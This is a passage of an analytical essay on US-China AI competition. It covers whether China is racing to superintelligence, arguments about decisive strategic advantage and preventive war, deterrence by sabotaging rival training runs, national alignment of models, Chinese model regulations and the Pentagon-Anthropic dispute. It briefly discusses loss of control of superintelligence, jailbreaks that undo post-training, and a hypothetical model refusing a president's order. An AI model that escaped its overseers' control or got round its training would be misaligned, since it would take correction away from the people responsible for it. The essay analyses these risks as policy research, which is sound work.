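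Chinese officials often say that AI must be "safe" and "controllable", but both words have more than one meaning. *Anquan*, the word translated as "safe", covers protection from both accidents and enemies, according to a translator's note to the AI Plus instructions. "Controllable" can mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves. But when planners ask for an "independent, controllable" base of hardware and software, they mean one that foreigners cannot cut off. "Safe and controllable" AI might therefore mean AI that cannot escape its operators or AI that Washington cannot disable. Chinese rules add another kind of control by restricting what models may tell the public. Xi's phrase "under human control" is clearer, and it at least shows that he considers loss of control an appropriate subject for a head of state to discuss.

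### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, has called the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", and his paper on the subject is titled *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He disputes the claim that the race has an end point at which one country wins, which is much stronger than the claim that the two countries compete, and he doesn't deny the latter.

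The adoption targets support him. Computing power that runs assistants for hundreds of millions of people cannot train the next frontier model at the same time, so a government that expected AGI soon would probably not make housekeeping a priority. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and puts broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, expects planners to bet heavily on AI systems such as robots and humanoids. She is not sure the bet will work, and the full title of her *China's next five-year bet on AI* includes the phrase "a lot of hype".

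The plans also don't describe anything like a Manhattan Project. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working closely together, so a government in a hurry would gather its best chips in a few places and give them to its best laboratory. The Five-Year Plan includes a national computing network, but the network the planners describe is more like an electricity grid. They want standards for connecting data centres, a platform to monitor and schedule computing power, a better match between supply and demand, and lower costs for small companies. They promise only feasibility studies for the very largest clusters. The network could still help China concentrate computing power later, because a government that can route it to thousands of small firms may be able to route it to one laboratory.

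Sceptics of the race also point out that Chinese companies spend much less on AI infrastructure than American ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that cannot buy the best chips will spend less on them whether or not it wants to race.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips is more telling, because the government could have accepted them but left most of them waiting in Hong Kong. If it had expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate all others, and expected this within three years, it would have had a strong reason to take the chips and worry about dependence later. The refusal makes more sense if Chinese leaders expect a long competition, in which a domestic chip industry is worth more than a temporary boost. They might also have overestimated their own chips, or feared that American ones were not secure, but the refusal is hard to reconcile with an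 effort to reach AGI as fast as possible.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He calls the belief that China would carry on if the United States slowed down "complete BS". The plans don't support a claim that strong, because they show only what Chinese officials wanted while the United States was moving fast. Nobody has yet seen how those officials would respond to a US slowdown.

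### The case that China is racing

The Jamestown Foundation article challenges the sceptics most directly. It calls AGI a top-priority project of the Communist Party's technology planners and argues that Beijing has combined adoption and frontier research in "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power" rather than choosing between them. This is economically plausible, because companies that sell AI to factories and hospitals earn money for research and learn where their models fail. American firms do the same. OpenAI has millions of customers and is still interested in AGI, so China's focus on adoption doesn't prove that it has no such interest.

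The article also cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with support from the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ambiguity of the Chinese term matters less here because the institute's whole purpose is general intelligence. But funding a research institute is much less than organising a country around its goal. Governments also fund fusion research without organising their countries around it, and the Five-Year Plan lists fusion two lines below AI.

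Chinese company leaders have spoken about AGI much more bluntly than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate aim. These statements show that AGI is not a purely American obsession, but they are weaker evidence of companies' plans than they appear. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* cautions that they often reflect personal views, because people within a company often don't share a definition of AGI. It also reports that Zhu Song-Chun, the dean of the Beijing institute, thinks most people use AGI simply as a fundraising term.

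A company's ambitions are not automatically the state's, but in China the two may be getting closer. The Five-Year Plan promises businesses a larger part in national decisions about science and technology. Leading companies that take on state research projects will also get more freedom to choose the technical approach. If Alibaba's managers believe in superintelligence, they will have opportunities to persuade officials, and perhaps to pursue it with state support.

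The Five-Year Plan also prioritises the armed forces' move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. This is good evidence of an arms race in the ordinary sense, but poor evidence of a race to superintelligence. A drone that can recognise a ship and follow it without a pilot is dangerous, but it doesn't require anything close to AGI.

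China's drive for chips is harder to interpret. A country would need its own advanced chips to race for superintelligence without the United States being able to block it, and it would also need them to keep making cars and phones during a trade war. The planners list chips beside machine tools and biomanufacturing, which suggests that they are worried about supply in general, but once China has the chips it can use them for either purpose.

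Comparing the two countries' best models does not settle whether China is racing to superintelligence. Benchmarks measure performance on a fixed set of tasks, usually after a model's release, so they miss whatever a laboratory keeps private. They also cannot distinguish a Chinese company that is racing and losing from one that is content to follow a few months behind at lower cost. Even the Jamestown article, which argues that Beijing is serious about AGI, assumes that the Americans are ahead, since it says that success would "close the gap with U.S. firms". The mood in China does seem to have changed. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun sums up the message of science officials five years ago as "we don't want to be too far behind the US". Many researchers found the new plan more confident, but China could be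 confident in its technology while pursuing any of the goals in dispute.

Finally, a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, just as the Manhattan Project did not. Outsiders might notice a very large computing cluster, which needs buildings, electricity and a great many chips, but they could easily miss a decision by a few leaders to give one laboratory whatever it asks for. The possibility of secrecy is a reason for uncertainty, but it does not justify assuming that the programme exists, because then both China's silence about AGI and any announcement would count as evidence of a race.

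The evidence supports a weaker version of the second premise. China is competing with the United States for markets, influence, military strength and technological independence, and some of its companies want to build AGI, but there is little sign so far that its government has organised the country to reach superintelligence first. The weaker version is enough to support the case for the United States building better models and selling them abroad, but not the case for skipping safety tests because China might win permanently next year.

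### Could American racing make the claim true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that the fiction of a race could become self-fulfilling. A Chinese official who regards superintelligence as a Californian enthusiasm and is content to "explore" might read the American calls for a Manhattan Project and for global dominance in AI. He could not tell how much of this was salesmanship. If he ignored the Americans and they were right about the prize, China could lose everything, whereas an unnecessary crash programme would only waste money. He might therefore recommend one, and American officials who found out about it would take it as proof that China had been racing all along.

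Something like this may already have happened with chips. Washington restricted sales because it feared Chinese progress, and Beijing's planners now promise unconventional measures to do without American suppliers. The controls turned dependence on American chips from a theoretical weakness into a daily problem for Chinese companies, which made self-reliance much easier to justify. They cannot be the whole explanation, though, since China's official ambitions in high technology go back decades, as DigiChina notes.

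If Chinese leaders changed their minds about AGI, they could act quickly. AI agents had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the Five-Year Plan, and Trivium China calls the speed of such policy responses "sometimes startling". The word "explore" in a March 2026 plan is therefore a weak guide to Beijing's policy in 2028. Supporters of racing can fairly say that the United States should prepare for a change of policy, but some ways of preparing, such as a public Manhattan Project, would make that change more likely.

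American restraint would not guarantee Chinese restraint either. The Chinese government can see what frontier models do, and a sudden advance by an American company might alarm it more than any speech. The government might also decide to race because China's own companies told it that AGI was within reach. In either case, the first signs would probably be practical decisions, such as letting in the H200s from Hong Kong or ordering chips moved from many companies to one.

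## Would getting there first bring lasting power, or war?

Those who most want the United States to reach superintelligence first argue that even if China is not racing today, it could start at any time, and that whoever finishes first may stay ahead for good. They could be right about how large the advantage would be. But the more lasting it looks, the more reason a rival has to stop the leader from getting it, by force if necessary.

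### The case for staying ahead

The fullest version of the case is *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Among other things, he fears a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers, who could refuse an order or join a coup. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey, and use AI systems to check each citizen for disloyalty. Aschenbrenner says his worry goes beyond the belief that "our values are better". He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still experiment and correct its mistakes.

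He doesn't claim to know what the Chinese government would do with such power either. It might leave other countries alone, but he thinks it would be reckless to rely on its restraint, given that it has put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed freedom in Hong Kong and built a system of mass surveillance.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the military value of a lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. If it does, a lead of one to three years could matter as much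 as the coalition's did.

He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed country. Better sensors might find that country's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile.

Aschenbrenner argues that an agreement with China not to build such an AI would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side very little. But if a few months' lead in AI could decide everything, a country that cheated would gain a decisive advantage. He therefore wants the United States to bargain from strength. Once its victory was clear, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer China a share of the peaceful benefits, in return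 for rules on safety and on who may build what. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology.

A lead could also give a country time to be careful. During an intelligence explosion, developers might need to stop for six months to check that they can still trust and control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do that and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead could be overtaken. This part of the case appeals to people who worry more about losing control of AI than about China.

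Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar proposal in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps turn that into a durable advantage. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

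Amodei now puts much more weight on the danger of going too fast. In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. By September he had concluded that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still warns that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, explains that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China and accepts that this limits how far they can slow down. In Aschenbrenner's terms, Amodei would start spending the lead now, but not all of it.

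Anthropic believes the US has a large lead over China. In a 2026 policy paper, the company described computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models and said the task was "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that, according to an analysis cited in the paper, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

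### From a small lead to a decisive one

A 20-year lead in weapons would worry any general, but no AI company is that far ahead of its rivals. People who argue that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage have to explain how a lead of months could become much larger, and they usually point to an intelligence explosion. Amadori and colleagues report that people who expect one don't think a shortage of chips or electricity would stop it for long, because the AI systems could help design better chips. In this scenario, the leader would then use its systems to invent weapons and defences that nobody else has.

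The same lead in time gives a larger advantage when AI capability grows faster. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles once a year on some agreed scale. A laboratory three months ahead then has systems about 19% more capable than its rival's. If AI takes over the research and capability starts to double every month, the same three-month lead makes the laboratory's systems eight times as capable as its rival's.

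If the rival follows the same path, though, it will still have the leader's present systems in three months. A leader with many more chips might widen the gap, but otherwise the advantage becomes permanent only if the leader acts before the rival catches up. Amadori and colleagues say this would mean forcibly stopping every other AI programme, by threat or by attack. Some supporters hope that diplomatic pressure would be enough. Either way, being first would not bring lasting power by itself, because the leader would also have to coerce a nuclear-armed state within a few months.

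### Nuclear weapons, spies and slow armies

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, which limits what the Gulf War can show about China. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. He argues that countermeasures could thwart the methods people usually propose, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues also cite work suggesting that AI might make some nuclear forces easier to protect.

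One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows how hard it would be to disarm a nuclear power. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That is an excellent result against conventional weapons, but it means three missiles got through, and with nuclear warheads those three could have destroyed three cities. A state planning to disarm China would need to do better than 99%, on the first attempt, against an enemy that had been preparing for it.

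Against this, Rendall and colleagues suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to bet a country's survival on Fearon being right, but only weak support for thinking he is wrong, because it starts from a contest whose result we already know. It also wouldn't reassure a president deciding whether to strike, since he would be relying on a system that nobody had tried in a nuclear war.

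Spies could also shrink the lead. Aschenbrenner thinks the key ideas behind a frontier model could fit into a one-hour phone call, and in 2024 he called it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. A thief who took a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would not need to train his own. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner wants to lock the laboratories down, but heavy surveillance may drive away good researchers, and if everything moves to a few secure sites, an enemy would need to hit fewer targets.

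A stolen model still needs chips to run on, and the American advantage in chips looks safer. Yet The Decoder also reports that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to American computing power in foreign data centres. If Anthropic is right about the chips, Nvidia's 25-to-1 advantage over Huawei has so far given the United States a rather small lead in models. The true ratio between the two countries is smaller, because Huawei makes only some of the chips Chinese companies use. Still, anyone who expects a lead in chips to become dominance has to explain why it hasn't yet produced a large lead in models. Their best explanation is that the intelligence explosion hasn't happened.

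It also takes time to put an invention to use. When the Gulf War began, the coalition's troops already had guided bombs and night sights and were trained to use them. A superintelligence might design a better drone quickly, but somebody would still have to build it in large numbers. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes on AI and education, asks why people treat the best model as decisive and overlook "manufacturing, energy, education, engineering talent" and much else. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination.

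Aschenbrenner replies that the first superintelligences might provide a decisive advantage on their own, before anyone deployed them widely, because they could hack an enemy's forces and shut them down. This would remove the need for the factories, but it makes the claim much narrower. The advantage would come from cyberattacks in the first few months, against an enemy who knows they are possible, and the attacks would have to disable its nuclear weapons along with everything else.

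A decisive advantage is still possible despite these doubts, but it would require a fast intelligence explosion, good security and a way around nuclear retaliation, all at once. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark goes further and says that the strategy of winning through a coalition of democracies harms American security. The best argument for that conclusion does not depend on these doubts.

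### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept what the advocates of racing believe and ask what would follow. Their argument about war goes like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. States know this. They act rationally and care about their own survival above all.
3. For the advantage to be decisive, it must come suddenly and it must defeat nuclear deterrents. Otherwise rivals could keep pace, or could still threaten to retaliate.
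4. A state that waits until its rival's system works will therefore have no defence left.
5. So it has a strong reason to attack while its rival is still building the system.

A nuclear power normally has no need to attack first, because it can retaliate after an attack. If China expected to lose that ability, it would have to use its forces or its hackers beforehand or accept living at America's mercy. Katzke and Futerman imagine a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons, rather than an all-out nuclear strike, which would be suicidal. China would hope that the United States would not think the attack worth a full nuclear war.

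China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first, although its recent build-up has made some analysts doubt the promise. The promise does not rule out a cyberattack. Chinese strategists also write about a form of stability that depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other, and a system that made America invulnerable would end it.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and they say the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but a project of this size needs enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and many researchers, all of which a foreign government can watch. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, and so prefer racing to war.

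That third possibility is a problem for the idea of using a lead to make AI safer, because the lead that allows the most safety work is also the most likely to provoke an attack. A two-year lead would give American developers time for caution, but Chinese leaders would also see that they were going to lose. They would still have some hope if the lead were only two months, but then the Americans would have no time. Successful espionage would keep the race close, which would again leave little time for safety work, and China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal the technology.

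Even without a war, a system that could overpower every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a sudden leap in ability would leave them little time to learn how to keep control. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever did control it might become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Their table of illustrative payoffs matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's. Read that way, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.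 On these numbers, a government that thought its rival only 15% likely to hold back should still hold back itself.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is entirely about one of them, the payoff for racing alone. He thinks a state that races alone wins "complete dominance", so he would put its payoff far above 10. Each side would then have a reason to cheat on a treaty even if it trusted the other completely. Katzke and Futerman put the payoff at 2 because they expect a lone racer to risk attack, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. They also assume that states want safety more than supremacy. If a leader wants supremacy for its own sake and thinks the risks are small, the trust dilemma no longer applies.

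### Where the argument can fail

Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is about to finish building it and sees a 10% chance of losing control, which could end humanity. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk.

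The example leaves out the danger of an attack. Suppose going ahead also brings a 15% chance of a war as bad as the other disasters. The total risk of disaster is then 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, and the United States should hold back. With a 5% chance of war, the total is 14.5%, and it should go ahead. So the argument works only if an attack is fairly likely or the risk of losing control is already fairly high.

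An attack may be less likely than the argument suggests, because spending money on AI takes much less conviction than starting a war. A Chinese leader who thought superintelligence 20% likely to be decisive might well fund a programme of his own but be unwilling to attack the United States. His belief might grow stronger as the technology came closer, so the danger would be greatest near the end. But if the intelligence explosion took only a few months, it might be over while governments were still arguing about what was happening.

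The argument also gives too little attention to the possibility that China's leaders do not yet understand what is at stake. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an extraordinary effort once they do, and he wants the United States to be far ahead by then. That is a reason to race while China is not racing, but the plan depends on China not noticing, and a public American crash programme would make the stakes obvious to its leaders.

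Even if Katzke and Futerman's argument is right, it doesn't apply to most of the competition between the two countries. They say the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. If progress is gradual and spreads through the economy, other states can keep up and have no need to attack. The argument against racing applies only to those who believe superintelligence would give the winner decisive power, and it gets stronger the more firmly they believe this.

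Aschenbrenner recognizes part of the problem. He concedes that the incentives to strike first "will be tremendous", and he would offer China a deal partly to avoid last-minute attacks on American projects. But he would make the offer once the United States was sure to win, when Chinese leaders would be most frightened. They would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without consequences. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan depends on China not attacking beforehand and the United States caring about safety afterwards. They see little sign that the current American administration does.

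### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments could use the threat of attacks on AI projects to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had both urged Washington to compete harder with China. The paper argues that no state should seek sole control of superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. It calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

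A government worried about a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It might then escalate to secretly corrupting a training run, or to using cyberattacks to cut off a data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centre. If each government knows the other can do this, neither gains by rushing for dominance, and each has a reason to let the other see that its work is harmless. Both could go on building ordinary AI. The scheme is attractive because it needs no treaty and very little trust.

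But deterrence by sabotage is harder to rely on than nuclear deterrence. A state with nuclear weapons can retaliate after an attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act before the danger arrives, so it must know when that is about to happen. Data centres are easy to see from space, but an intelligence explosion might consist of better software running in existing data centres, which from outside could look like ordinary heavy use. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about detection, since today's methods would require the very largest data centres, but they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

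The proposal also depends on sabotage being effective. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its computing across several countries. Ruining one training run might delay it by only a few weeks. A developer with more capable AI may also be better at finding intruders. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed changes it would need in order to deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues cite researchers with different views and say only that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work.

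If cyberattacks fail to stop a rival's AI project, the next step in escalation is a missile strike on its data centres. The data centres that train frontier models are in the United States and China, so the country that was hit would have to decide whether the strike was a limited act of sabotage or the start of a war. It might not believe the attacker's assurances that there would be no further strikes. Even before any missile strike, a government might mistake an ordinary power failure for sabotage by its rival. It might also bomb a data centre to stop a training run that was never going to produce anything dangerous.

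Still, the critics have not shown that the threat of mutual sabotage would have no effect, since a threat can deter even when the sabotage is uncertain. A company that saw a 30% chance of losing a $10 billion training run might be more careful about how it looked to the other side, and so might its government. The threat may discourage an open bid for dominance, even if it is too weak to stop a secret or very fast one.

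### How likely is an attack?

States that feared a rival's rise have started preventive wars before, but Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that one would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and most policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction until it is too late to act. A state might also be unable to destroy a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, citing, among others, a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. Unlike a missile site, a data centre looks like a warehouse, and it probably also does civilian work such as handling email.

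As a contrary example, Katzke and Futerman cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change in the balance of power. Leaders might do so again if they had clear evidence that a rival's AI systems were going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about the AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players risk nothing and a game reflects its designers' assumptions about how powerful the technology will become. But it at least suggests that people who accept those assumptions readily think of attacking.

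A deliberate attack on an AI programme may be less likely than a crisis over something else that AI makes harder to control. Leaders who thought their nuclear forces might soon be vulnerable could be quicker to use them, even if Fearon is right that the forces would have been safe. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already got into its systems. Both sides would have very little time to sort through large amounts of machine-generated information, some of it false. Governments that were losing ground might be tempted to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions, and governments that feared being disarmed might break their promises to keep humans in charge.

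AI might also calm some crises. It could help to monitor arms agreements, and it may be less prone than tired officials to panic or misjudgement. The political scientist Sarah Kreps has argued that faster progress towards AGI could even improve stability. Much would depend on whether both governments had the same information and believed it, because an AI forecast of imminent victory that only one of them saw would not calm a crisis.

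Taiwan is the obvious place for a conflict to start, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960. An attack on the island's chip factories, or a blockade, could slow the American AI programme without hitting an American city, so a Chinese leader might think it less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than a strike on a data centre in the United States. It would also cut off chips that Chinese companies still want, which gives China a reason to hold back, though that reason weakens as China makes more of its own chips.

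## Whose interest would a nationally aligned model serve?

If the United States builds the most advanced AI first and no war follows, somebody still has to decide what the system is for. The president, the Pentagon, the company that trained it and the public may all want different things. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in two courts over what the company's models may do, and both said they were protecting Americans.

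### Values, obedience and benefit

The national-interest claim, that an AI system built in a country will serve that country's interests, can mean at least three things. The model might share its country's values and make the judgements that its people or laws would endorse. It might obey its country's government. Or its use might leave the nation better off, regardless of what the model values or whom it obeys.

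Politicians often treat spreading their country's values and controlling AI as a single aim, though a country could achieve either without the other. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted the rest of the world to adopt American values and also wanted the United States to "control this global AI agenda".

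A president might hear that terrorists will attack next week and order the government's model to read every citizen's private messages without the warrant the law requires for each search. A model with the values in the country's constitution would refuse, while an obedient one would start reading. Which of them benefits the nation depends on what happens next, and nobody can be sure of that when the president gives the order. If the search finds the terrorists and then stops, obeying may save thousands of people who would have died if the model had refused. But if the president keeps the search going to find out who plans to vote against him, obeying may do the country more harm than the attack would have done.

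*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses "alignment target" to mean the group whose goals a system pursues. The system gives no weight to the aims of anyone outside that group. If the target is the nation, this excludes foreigners, and if it is the government, this also excludes most of the nation's own citizens.

They also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its target's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which the system's goals change as the target's do. In a democracy, a model statically aligned with one administration might keep pursuing that administration's aims after voters had replaced it. A dynamically aligned model would serve the next administration just as well, but it might also serve someone who had taken office by force.

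### From the public to the model

A model will serve the public through its government only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The government has to want what the public wants, the developer has to do what the government wants, the developer's model specification has to express that, and training has to turn the specification into behaviour.

Elections are a crude way to tell a government what to do about AI, because voters also care about prices, jobs and wars. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Even a government that knows what the public wants may struggle to get it from an AI company, which has to please customers and shareholders and understands its model better than officials do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have an incentive to align models with paying users, even if this weakens protections against misuse.

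A specification can also fail because its aims conflict. Developers commonly want their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An army doctor who asks how a nerve agent spreads needs an honest and helpful answer, but a terrorist could use the same answer to kill people. Developers have to specify which aim takes priority, and they can't foresee every case.

The developer then has to turn the text into behaviour through post-training. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer uses the second model's predictions as scores and trains the original model to produce answers that score well. In constitutional AI, a variation that Anthropic developed, a language model compares the answers, guided by a list of written principles.

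Both methods make some answers more likely than others, but neither guarantees that the model will follow the specification. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", inputs that get round the training, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that a tiny amount of further training can undo it. A government that dictated every word of a specification would therefore still have to find out how the model behaved.

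### What China requires of its models

China's government tells developers directly what values their models should express. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require anyone offering such a service to the public in mainland China to "uphold core socialist values". Drexel still cited this requirement in June 2026 and interprets it as adherence to the Communist Party's view of history and morality.

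The phrase is open to interpretation. The party's official list of twelve core values includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, all of which an American company might also put in a specification, but in China the party decides what they mean in practice. The measures are clearer about what they prohibit, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image.

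A company whose service could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. To prepare, companies were expected to have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse to answer, according to a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. The model had to refuse at least 95% of them. Companies also needed at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. A developer therefore could not pass simply by making its model avoid politics.

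These rules mainly govern what a chatbot tells the public. They do not apply to systems that a company or institute develops but does not offer to the public, such as a laboratory's most advanced unreleased model. Complying with them also does not show that a model is loyal in any deeper sense. A model could give the party's view of Taiwan every time and still pursue a goal that nobody intended when running a power station.

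Drexel worries that cheap Chinese open-source models will carry the party's values abroad. They may, since most people use a model without modifying it. But if further training can undo a model's post-training as cheaply as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report, foreign developers who dislike those values can change them. China's regulator can review a model before its release but has little control over what foreigners do to it afterwards.

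### What would American values be?

The US federal government has tried to influence models' answers mainly through what it buys. In July 2025, on the day his administration published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It instructed agencies to buy only language models that met two principles. The models had to give truthful answers to requests for facts or analysis, acknowledging uncertainty, and be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that did not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

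Trump's order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, which few people would defend as accurate. Still, it is odd to define neutrality by naming an idea that one party particularly dislikes. A later president could keep the word "neutral" and name a different dogma. The order is much narrower than the Chinese measures because developers can sell whatever they like to customers other than the federal government. But a company that wants to train one model for all its customers may find it easier to meet the federal standard everywhere.

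Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that American leaders have not worked out what American AI should be for. He finds three views of how AI could come to carry American values. Many leaders assume that if the United States gets far enough ahead, its values will spread by themselves, as British law and language once spread with British industry. Others think developers have to build the values in deliberately and then sell the results abroad. The third view, which Washington takes least seriously, is that rival powers will gradually agree on rules, as they did for nuclear weapons.

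He thinks the first view gets far too much attention. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so neither country is likely to get the kind of lead that would spread its values automatically. He also points to the internet. American engineers designed it to resist central control, but the Chinese government turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship with help from American companies.

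Drexel also criticizes his own side. He says leading American developers may already weaken democracy more than they strengthen it, because of deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and the amplification of extreme content. He calls for a president's council or a congressional commission to develop a vision of democratic AI.

A commission might clarify the disagreement but would struggle to end it. The Biden administration published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" less than three years before Trump's order against "woke AI", and both are official American statements about what AI should be like. Drexel's best example of American values in AI is constitutional AI, which he says is meant to evoke the US Constitution. But the "constitution" is a list of principles chosen by the developer, and an early version of Anthropic's borrowed from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of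 Human Rights.

Americans broadly agree that the government should not tell people what to think. A model that followed this principle would reflect an important American value, but any administration might find it hard to use for its own purposes.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic was an early supplier of frontier AI to the American military. In July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Defence and intelligence agencies reportedly used its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

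The two sides then disagreed over the terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that today's models were too unreliable to use in such weapons without endangering soldiers and civilians, and that the surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth formally designated the company in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

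The company won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking out and called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

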